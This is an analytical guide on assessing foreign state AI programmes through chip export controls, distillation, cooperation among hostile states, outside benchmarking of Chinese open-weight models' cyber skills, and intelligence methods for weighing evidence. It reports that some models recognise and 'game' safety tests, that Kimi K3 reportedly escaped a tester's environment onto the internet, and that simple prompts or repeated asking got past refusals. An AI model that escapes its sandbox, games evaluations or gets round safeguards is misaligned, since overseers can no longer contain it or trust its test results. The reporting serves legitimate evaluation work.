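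China's continued demand for foreign chips suggests how hard they are to replace. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek tried and failed to train its V4 model on processors from the Chinese company Huawei, then went back to Nvidia's, which significantly delayed the release. If one of China's best laboratories could not make the switch, an assessor should be sceptical when a weaker state announces that its own chips will soon replace imports.

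### Rented computing and the November 2026 rule

A state that can't import chips can rent the use of them in another country. It sends data and instructions to a data centre there, and no hardware crosses the border. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that US export controls were based on the assumption that this kind of access could be stopped, but provided no means of stopping it.

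Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may also have bought advanced chips for subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia after May 2025, when Washington said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said companies headquartered in China had needed licences all along, wherever the chips were going.

BIS closed more of the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which it says is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in, or owned from, a country under a US arms embargo. Taking on such customers later can also require a licence. The rule also requires licences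 for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several that work as one. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. For an H100 at 16 bits, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. In a 90-day run at 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 6% of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The rule therefore covers any serious attempt to train a large model, but a hacking unit that only wants to run one would stay far below the threshold.

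Most coverage concerns China, but Russia, Iran and North Korea are also under US arms embargoes, so their companies fall under the same rule. The rule depends on the exporter knowing who the customer is, which a front company can conceal. An earlier rule, from January 2026, also requires exporters of some chips to give BIS a list of intended remote users located in these countries or owned from them, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. These lists could become useful evidence, though a hostile intelligence service is unlikely to appear on one under its own name.

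The reaction in China gave outsiders a rare measure of how much Chinese developers depend on foreign computing. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter expect the gap to grow to a year or more if the company loses overseas computing entirely. If the gap depended only on computing power, that would mean at least half of Moonshot's supply was abroad. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of the year, but one source thought the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

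Unnamed people made these forecasts within days of the rule taking effect, and Chinese companies might exaggerate the damage to persuade Washington to relent. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Business Times also cites an index on which the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, while Asian data centres looked for American clients to replace Chinese ones. A loss of Chinese demand could explain the lower price, but AI shares were falling in the same weeks and other customers may have been cutting back. The release dates of the next Kimi and GLM models will be better evidence than the forecasts or the rental price.

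Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their models. If the rule slows the two companies, it will also delay the models that Russia and North Korea can download, even if neither country has rented any chips.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation lets a developer take a model's abilities without taking its weights. A stronger "teacher" model answers questions, and the developer trains a "student" model on the answers. In a 2024 Chinese university project, researchers turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports this project, which Reuters found in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports an earlier Reuters review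 of more than 80 papers and patents, which found military researchers distilling OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Papers and patents are evidence of research, but an assessor would need more to conclude that the army uses the results.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six companies of distilling US models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They add that the Chinese government was likely aware, a weaker charge than saying it gave the orders. The Chinese policy documents that Reuters read encourage distillation in general but contain no instruction to distil American models.

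China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the same week. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that the ministry had already said in July that many US companies distil Chinese models. The ministry is right that the technique is normal and legal, but its reply does not address the fraudulent accounts, and distilling a model whose developer has published the weights is different from evading a ban on access.

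A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, gives technical reasons to think that distillation plays the smaller role. Developers use answers from another model, the "teacher", mainly in an early stage of fine-tuning, with datasets on the order of a million prompts. They then do a long process of filtering, further training and reinforcement learning, which accounts for a growing share of the final performance. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Anthropic counted 150,000 exchanges with its models by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. DeepSeek's exchanges would make up a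 fraction of one such dataset, and in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. MiniMax's would fill about thirteen datasets, though one long coding task can involve many exchanges.

Two experiments suggest that the benefit of distillation depends on how capable the student model already is. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small Llama model solved under 1% of a set of school mathematics problems before training on answers from commercial models, and 52% to 55% afterwards. On a harder set it rose from 1% to between 12% and 16%, but training on plain questions and answers was enough to reach 11%. *DistillGuard* (2026) used a more capable student, a Qwen model that scored 68.4% on a mathematics test before distillation and 67.8% after. The teacher was only a larger Qwen model, so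 the result doesn't rule out gains from a much stronger one.

The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks the timing means that Fable 5 probably had no effect. Government agencies can obtain company logs, so they are better placed to know what data Moonshot collected, but less well placed to know what difference it made. Kimi K3 ranked above Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard run by the testing company Arena. Arena's chief executive told The Information that the model challenges the view that Chinese developers advance simply by distilling.

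The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later updates of the DeepSeek models in mind, but they don't say so, and an assessor should check the advisory's individual entries before relying on them.

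The best evidence that distillation plays a large role is the delay to GLM-5.5, which one of The Business Times' sources attributed partly to better safeguards against distillation. If the source is right, distillation had been saving the lab time. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improved, Axios reports. The evidence supports the claim that distillation has made Chinese models cheaper and faster to develop, but it doesn't establish that distillation is the main reason for their progress. The question hardly matters for Russia or North Korea, because a state with few chips would gain more by downloading a finished Chinese model than by distilling an American one.

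### Exchanges among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

Partner states can also supply weapons, parts and experience. The CRINK Alliance Project's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (2025), a US Army study based on open sources, describes such transfers among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (CRINK). China is the most important supplier. Russia buys Chinese electronics for its drones, and Ukrainian intelligence says that Chinese firms also provide AI software. In 2024 Vladimir Putin told Sber's AI laboratory to work more closely with Chinese researchers. Iran supplied the Shahed attack drone, and Ukrainian forces have recovered Iranian-made Shaheds with onboard computers that can navigate despite jamming. Chinese manufacturers also work with Iranian drone units.

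China, Iran and North Korea, in turn, all study how AI performs in Ukraine, especially in drone swarms and reconnaissance. North Korea has also sent thousands of soldiers to support the fighting in Russia's Kursk region. The Army found no evidence that Pyongyang had offered Russia AI-enabled weapons, and thinks Kim Jong Un's announcements about such weapons are probably mostly propaganda.

The evidence behind these statements varies in quality. Evidence from a recovered drone is hard to dispute. Trade data can show that electronics reached Russia, but not which ones ended up in weapons. Ukrainian agencies examine more Russian drones than anyone else, but they also have an interest in exposing Chinese help, and Beijing denies giving direct military support. The study has only rumour about Sber's military work. It also uses "AI-enabled" loosely. A caption applies it to much of the wrecked Russian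 equipment displayed in Kyiv in August 2022, without identifying any AI system in it.

The Army's account fits ODNI's view that the four countries cooperate selectively and mostly in pairs. Each transfer the Army describes is between two countries, and it says their collaboration on AI is in an early phase. ODNI expects the countries' differing interests, and in some cases their fear of confronting the United States, to keep limiting their cooperation. All four can still learn from a war, because any government can observe one without permission.

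The two differ more about the future, with the Army expecting collaboration to speed up all four countries' adaptation and ODNI emphasising the constraints. The lack of help for Iran in its two recent wars, in June 2025 and from early 2026, is strong evidence that the partners are reluctant to take risks for one another. It is weaker evidence about trade, because a Chinese company can sell Iran drone parts at a profit without Beijing promising to defend Iran.

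Iran's own programme is modest. Its sovereign wealth fund has put more than $100 million into AI projects. Spending all of it on H100s at $25,000 each would buy about 4,000, though sanctions would raise the price. The Revolutionary Guards have built AI into drones, missile systems and electronic warfare equipment, according to the Army. In August 2024 the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said that merely using AI was no advantage and that Iran had to master its deeper layers, but on this budget the country will mostly be a user.

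The Army finished its study before the American attack of 2026. In March of that year, while the fighting continued, ODNI judged that the attack had destroyed Iran's ability to project power in the region and that, if a hostile regime survived, it would need years to rebuild its missile and drone forces. Iran may therefore have little equipment to spare for its partners. That matters less to Russia than it would have in 2022, because Russia now makes Shahed drones itself, with Chinese parts.

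## Testing foreign models without the developer's help

A Russian or North Korean agency that wants a capable model will probably download a Chinese one. A foreign government can download the same file and test the model's capabilities without asking the developer. This outside testing gives assessors an experiment that others can repeat, which is rare in work on state AI programmes.

Leading Chinese AI companies publish few safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine of these companies since 2021. It found published results for 31 models, and only nine had them by launch day. The companies may have run more tests in private, but a foreign government can't read those results.

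### From the download to the score

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers for its July 2026 report and sent no questions to Z.ai's service. Z.ai therefore could not alter the model during the test, and it never saw the questions, which it might otherwise have used to train its next model.

Wrong settings can make a good model look weak, so CAISI followed the developer's recommendations. It ran a compressed 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. For the mathematics tests, it added a short instruction from Z.ai on how to lay out the answer. Without that instruction, scores were 5–10% lower, which a careless tester could have reported as a weakness of the Chinese model.

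The tester then tries to reproduce a score that the developer has published. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) did this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A match rules out gross errors in the set-up, but it gives less assurance about hacking or programming tasks, where the model may use tools over hundreds of steps. Results on those tasks also depend on the scaffold, the software that carries out the model's commands and returns the output. CAISI gives every model the same simple scaffold and a fixed token budget. It acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for this reason.

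Using the same scaffold for every model makes the comparison fair, but a hacking unit would build one to suit its model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not tailor scaffolds to the open models it tested, and it acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that it probably underestimated them slightly.

Finally, the tester adds private benchmarks, because public test questions spread across the internet and end up in training data even if nobody means to cheat. CAISI wrote its own programming test, PortBench, in which the model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language. CAISI then runs hidden checks on the result. It also uses a set of abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, whose owners call it "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks.

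A model can recognise that it is being tested even when the test is secret. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. The test servers also need to be sealed off. In a letter released by the Democratic minority on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), Ro Khanna cites reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from an outside tester's environment in August and reached the open internet.

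### The scoring model

To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) from the record of successes and failures, which for the DeepSeek report covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

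A model's odds of success on a task, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI publishes ability on a larger scale, similar to chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success on the same task.

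DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The gap of 460 points gives a ratio of

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, its odds of success are 4 to 1. DeepSeek's odds are 14 times lower, at 4 to 14, so it would solve the task about 22% of the time (4/18). DeepSeek would solve about 88% of tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, and about 7% of those that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. Both scores have a margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the true ratio probably lies between 11 and 18.

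The conversion works for a single task but not for a benchmark average. GPT-5.5 scored 79% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. From that score, the formula would predict 21% for DeepSeek, which actually scored 46%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can explain much of the difference. If GPT-5.5 solves half the tasks in a test 99.9% of the time and the other half 57% of the time, it averages 78%. For DeepSeek, the formula predicts 98.6% on the first half and 8.6% on the second, an average of 54%.

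The model also assumes that a single number can describe ability, but DeepSeek's results cast doubt on this. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on three mathematics tests and one of two science tests, yet its overall score is 199 points lower because it did much worse at hacking, rewriting programs and puzzles. CAISI gives its five domains equal weight, and counting mathematics twice would have narrowed the gap. An assessor worried about cyberattacks should therefore use a scale fitted to hacking tests alone, which CAISI provided for GLM-5.2.

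### Eight months or two

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
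| SWE-Bench Verified (bug fixing, public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking, public) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

The six-month gap between the two estimates comes from the choice of tests, not from random error. If GPT-5 stood near 800 and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 about eight months later, the American frontier was rising by nearly 60 points a month, so a margin of error of 28 points equals about two weeks of progress.

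DeepSeek may have trained on material resembling the public tests, or its model may be weaker at long tasks with tools, which most of the public tests don't require. The hacking result is some evidence for weakness at long tasks, because CTF-Archive-Diamond is public and DeepSeek still scored 32%, less than half of GPT-5.5's score, although CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the tasks. Either explanation is a reason for an assessor to prefer CAISI's figure to the developer's, since a hacking unit needs help with problems that nobody has published.

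CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 also fell short of the developer's claims. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured 42% on PortBench, well below even the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

### Kimi K3 in a simulated attack

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the weights were due. They report that the way the model was hosted limited them to a small selection of tests. CAISI's estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is based on one benchmark and has a wide margin of error.

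That benchmark was ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But the credit covers every stage of an attack, and Kimi K3 did not complete the most serious stage, running the attacker's own code, for any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models completed it for 20 on average. If the 41 are a fair sample of such flaws, Kimi K3's zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%. A partial attack may also be useful to a unit with expert programmers who could finish it, but without them the unit would only have a way to crash the browser.

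Small differences on this benchmark should be interpreted cautiously. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% two weeks earlier, and the joint report doesn't explain the increase to 24%. That increase is about a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work.

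Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. With so few attempts, one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model began with access to it. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has directed it and given it access. Many clinics and town councils have systems like these, but a well-run bank does not.

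### Repeated tests of GLM-5.3

Several organisations with different interests tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, within weeks, which shows the main advantage of open weights for assessors. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found the model better at hacking than any other open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular got it to complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its test on 30 October and found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

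The most practical demonstration is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, which turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A government can respond by shortening the time between a fix's publication and its delivery to users, which requires no theory of θ and δ.

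### Testing with the safeguards off

Developers train models to refuse some requests and add separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. For its comparisons, CAISI could test the American models without these filters only by arrangement with the developers, whereas anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets a model without filters.

Testing models without filters is the right way to compare their skill, but it is a poor guide to how much of that skill an attacker can use. Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench with its filters off, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. However, a North Korean hacker can use all the skill GLM-5.2 showed in the test, while the public version of Opus 4.8 might block the work after a few messages.

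CAISI therefore ran separate tests with the usual protections in place. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which describe the same kind of work in neutral technical language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, and AISI got past most of these refusals by asking again. CAISI did not test versions retrained to stop refusing, so its capability scores may slightly understate what Chinese models can do for a user who has retrained them that way.

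Anthropic compared GLM-5.3's safeguards with those of its own Claude models in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but all of them failed against the protected Claude models. Anthropic chose the techniques and sells those Claude models in competition with Z.ai, so the contrast deserves less weight than CAISI's finding. Anthropic and CAISI agree, however, that GLM models will help to build attacks.

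### The objections to CAISI's reports

Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench, and CAISI belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American AI. A sceptic could suspect it of choosing tests on which Chinese models do badly. CAISI replies that it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. Independent data also support the pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models in general 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. CAISI could remove most of the remaining doubt by publishing old PortBench tasks once it has replaced them.

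The price comparison is more open to dispute. In September 2025, NIST announced that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. For the V4 Pro report, CAISI excluded every American model that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

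CAISI excluded expensive models, which left out the comparison that many buyers would make. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI argues that a buyer should compare models of similar ability, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is far weaker than Opus 4.6 on such tasks. That is reasonable for an office choosing a programming assistant. A hacking unit might prefer 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro to one with Opus 4.6 for the same money, provided the cheaper model has some chance of success.

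The political framing was at its worst in 2025, when Lutnick declared American dominance and concluded from the results that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", a conclusion no benchmark can establish. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no such statements, and CAISI has since published findings that don't fit the claim of American dominance, including DeepSeek's lower costs. The joint work with Britain also helps, because a second government has endorsed the results.

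The complaint that CAISI has stopped publishing some results has more substance. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, and with 7% in English. The later reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 have no section on propaganda. Khanna asked Lutnick to explain the omission and cited press reports that the White House had ousted two of CAISI's leaders within months and had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments.

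Khanna belongs to the opposition and relies on the press for the claims about interference, but anyone can check that the propaganda results are missing. In the government's defence, the AI Action Plan asks CAISI to publish such evaluations only "as appropriate", and CAISI still published a report on GLM-5.3 in September. Private testers have filled part of the gap. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to models for the testing company Vals AI and found that some Chinese ones readily criticised Beijing. Readers still can't tell whether CAISI collected propaganda results of its own or, if it did, whether they were reassuring or embarrassing.

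### How far behind the open models are

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level of capability and an open one matching it. An assessor can use it to estimate when a state that builds no strong models of its own will be able to use models as capable as today's best.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first matched its score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The model had not changed, but the lag grows every day until somebody publishes a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so a state looking for the strongest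 free model has good reason to choose a Chinese one.

The estimated lag between open-weight and closed models is longer for hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models.

| Source and date | Models and skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | about 8 months |
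| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 3 months |

The figures don't show a steady decline, because they cover different models, skills and tests. AISI has a consistent series for hacking, in which open models lagged closed ones by 6–10 months for most of 2025. In July 2026 it warned that the shorter lag might not last, because two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had just made some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded. Open models have since reached that level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched a closed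 model from June on three new simulated networks, and that the gap has broadly held.

At the rate American models improved between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a model three months behind has about 2.7 times lower odds of success on a given task, and a model seven months behind has about ten times lower odds. Defenders with access to the best closed models have the length of the lag to find and fix flaws before attackers can use similar skill without safeguards.

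### Users, purposes and secret models

Even precise measurements of GLM-5.3's abilities don't show whether a Russian intelligence unit has ever used it, or for what. Download counts hardly help, because an entire army can work from one download. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its own, which is some evidence of their relative popularity but doesn't identify their users.

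A state can also change the model after downloading it, by training it on stolen documents or records of earlier break-ins, and tests of the published weights would not detect this. A test score also doesn't show whether a state can run the model at scale. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips, which North Korea can't legally buy.

Secret models are the largest gap in this kind of testing. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the published scores earlier with private models. The test results therefore set a minimum for China's capabilities, because China can train strong models and choose which ones to release. If Beijing were keeping a stronger model for its armed forces, the table of lags would be the same. For North Korea, which depends mostly on what others publish, the results are closer to a maximum, unless a partner gives it a better model or its hackers steal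 one.

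## Weighing the evidence and stating confidence

Even after counting chips, tracing shipments and testing models, an assessor has only incomplete evidence. Customs records may show that a ministry bought AI processors, a captured drone may contain one of them, and a general may claim on television that the army has thousands more. The assessor has to decide how far to trust each piece of evidence and how much it should change the estimate.

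### Ranking evidence by how hard it is to fake

A state controls much of what outsiders see of its AI programme, so the assessor should ask how hard it would have been for the state to fake each piece of evidence. The table starts with the kind that is hardest to fake.

| Evidence | What a forger would have to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Captured hardware | Build a working device and let the enemy take it | How many others exist |
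| Forensic traces on servers | Break in while imitating another group's tools and habits | Who gave the order |
| Provider account records | Run convincing accounts for weeks | What the users do elsewhere |
| Procurement data | Place real orders, or sham ones through front companies | What the goods are for |
| Research papers | Write up plausible results | Whether the work left the laboratory |
| Official plans | Print a document | Whether money followed |
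| State media | Broadcast a claim | Nearly everything |

The ranking is only a starting point, because parts of a strong piece of evidence can be easy to forge. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its creators, whom US prosecutors later identified as Russian military intelligence officers, had copied features of North Korean hacking tools into it. Investigators discovered the forgery because one of the copied features didn't match the rest of the program.

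Evidence that is hard to fake may be irrelevant to the question. An official plan is easy to publish, but it may be the only evidence about 2030. Even state media show what a government wants others to believe, and their photographs sometimes accidentally reveal equipment.

NATO intelligence staffs grade a source's reliability from A to F and, separately, the report's credibility from 1 to 6. Separate grades are sensible because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar can hand over a genuine document.

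### Denial and deception

Denial means hiding real activity, and deception means showing observers false activity. AI work is easy to hide because a ministry can run a downloaded model on a closed network and forbid its engineers to publish. Deception can be easy too, since a hidden human pilot can make a drone look autonomous.

States have several reasons to exaggerate. They may hope to deter an attack or attract buyers for their weapons. Officials also exaggerate to their own leaders, who control their budgets. Zhu Songchun, who heads a large AI institute in Beijing, complained in a speech that China needs fewer celebratory headlines about AI and more serious analysis. According to the China Media Project, state media largely ignored the speech. A foreign analyst who relies on those headlines may therefore be misled by propaganda meant for a Chinese audience.

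These motives vary from claim to claim, so assessors need to ask how likely the state would be to make each claim if it were false, rather than discount every claim by the same amount.

### How far a report should move an estimate

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a new attack drone uses learned target recognition, meaning software trained on example pictures to pick out targets. State television then announces that it does. The analyst thinks the announcement was 95% likely if the claim is true and 70% likely if it is false. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds:

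new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false)

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 95/70, or about 1.36, to account for the announcement raises the odds to 0.34, a probability of about 25%. A defence laboratory then recovers one of the drones and finds a trained recognition network in its memory. If that discovery is ten times more likely when the claim is true, the odds rise to 3.4 and the probability to about 77%. The factor is only ten because the drone might be a prototype or might have been planted to mislead.

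The announcement has little effect on the estimate because this state would probably have made it whether or not it was true. If the state made false claims of this kind only 20% of the time, the same announcement would have raised the estimate to 54%. An analyst can estimate how often the state makes false claims by checking how many of its earlier boasts turned out to be true.

Repetition can mislead the analyst. If ten newspapers reprint the announcement and the analyst counts each as new evidence, the estimate rises from 20% to 84%, higher than it rose after the drone was recovered. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from a presidential inquiry into American intelligence on Iraq's weapons, found this problem in the President's Daily Brief, where a stream of short reports on one topic seemed to confirm a claim even when they all came from the same source.

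### Probability terms and confidence levels

Few ministers want to read odds, but words such as "possible" mean different things to different people. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires US agencies to express probability with one of two sets of terms.

| Term | Equivalent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
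| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

In the drone example, the announcement leaves the claim "unlikely", and the recovered hardware makes it "likely".

Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. An analyst may give one claim a 50% chance after years of close study, and give another the same chance because nobody knows anything about it. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

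Likelihood and confidence are still related, because weak evidence can't justify near-certainty. The National Intelligence University (2024) illustrates this with two invented countries. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and express moderate confidence in that judgement. Writing that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, but with low confidence, would make no sense.

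The university's analysis, which uses information up to April 2019, strongly criticises confidence levels. The directive never defines "high", "moderate" or "low", so agencies apply different criteria, and many analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the sources, but it dropped the experiment. An assessor could make confidence levels more useful by asking how much one plausible new report would change the estimate. By that test, confidence in the 77% figure should be low because the figure depends on a single drone.

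A former analyst argues in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that seven bands are too many and that very few assessments use them, and proposes four instead. Two of the official bands are 25 percentage points wide, so the objection that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five points is overstated. But if analysts do ignore the scale, a simpler one that they use would be better.

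The directive also tells analysts to say when a major judgement has changed. ODNI broke this rule in its 2026 threat assessment when it changed its judgement about China's ambition for 2030 without explanation.

### Alternatives, indicators and dissent

The directive requires analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations. One common method, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed, is to list the hypotheses side by side and look for evidence that counts against each. Suppose a captured drone carries an AI chip. The drone might use it to choose targets, to navigate by comparing camera pictures with a stored map, or only to compress video, because the manufacturer bought the cheapest chip available. The chip fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help analysts choose between them. Finding a stored map on board would favour navigation, and finding a network trained on pictures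 of tanks would favour targeting.

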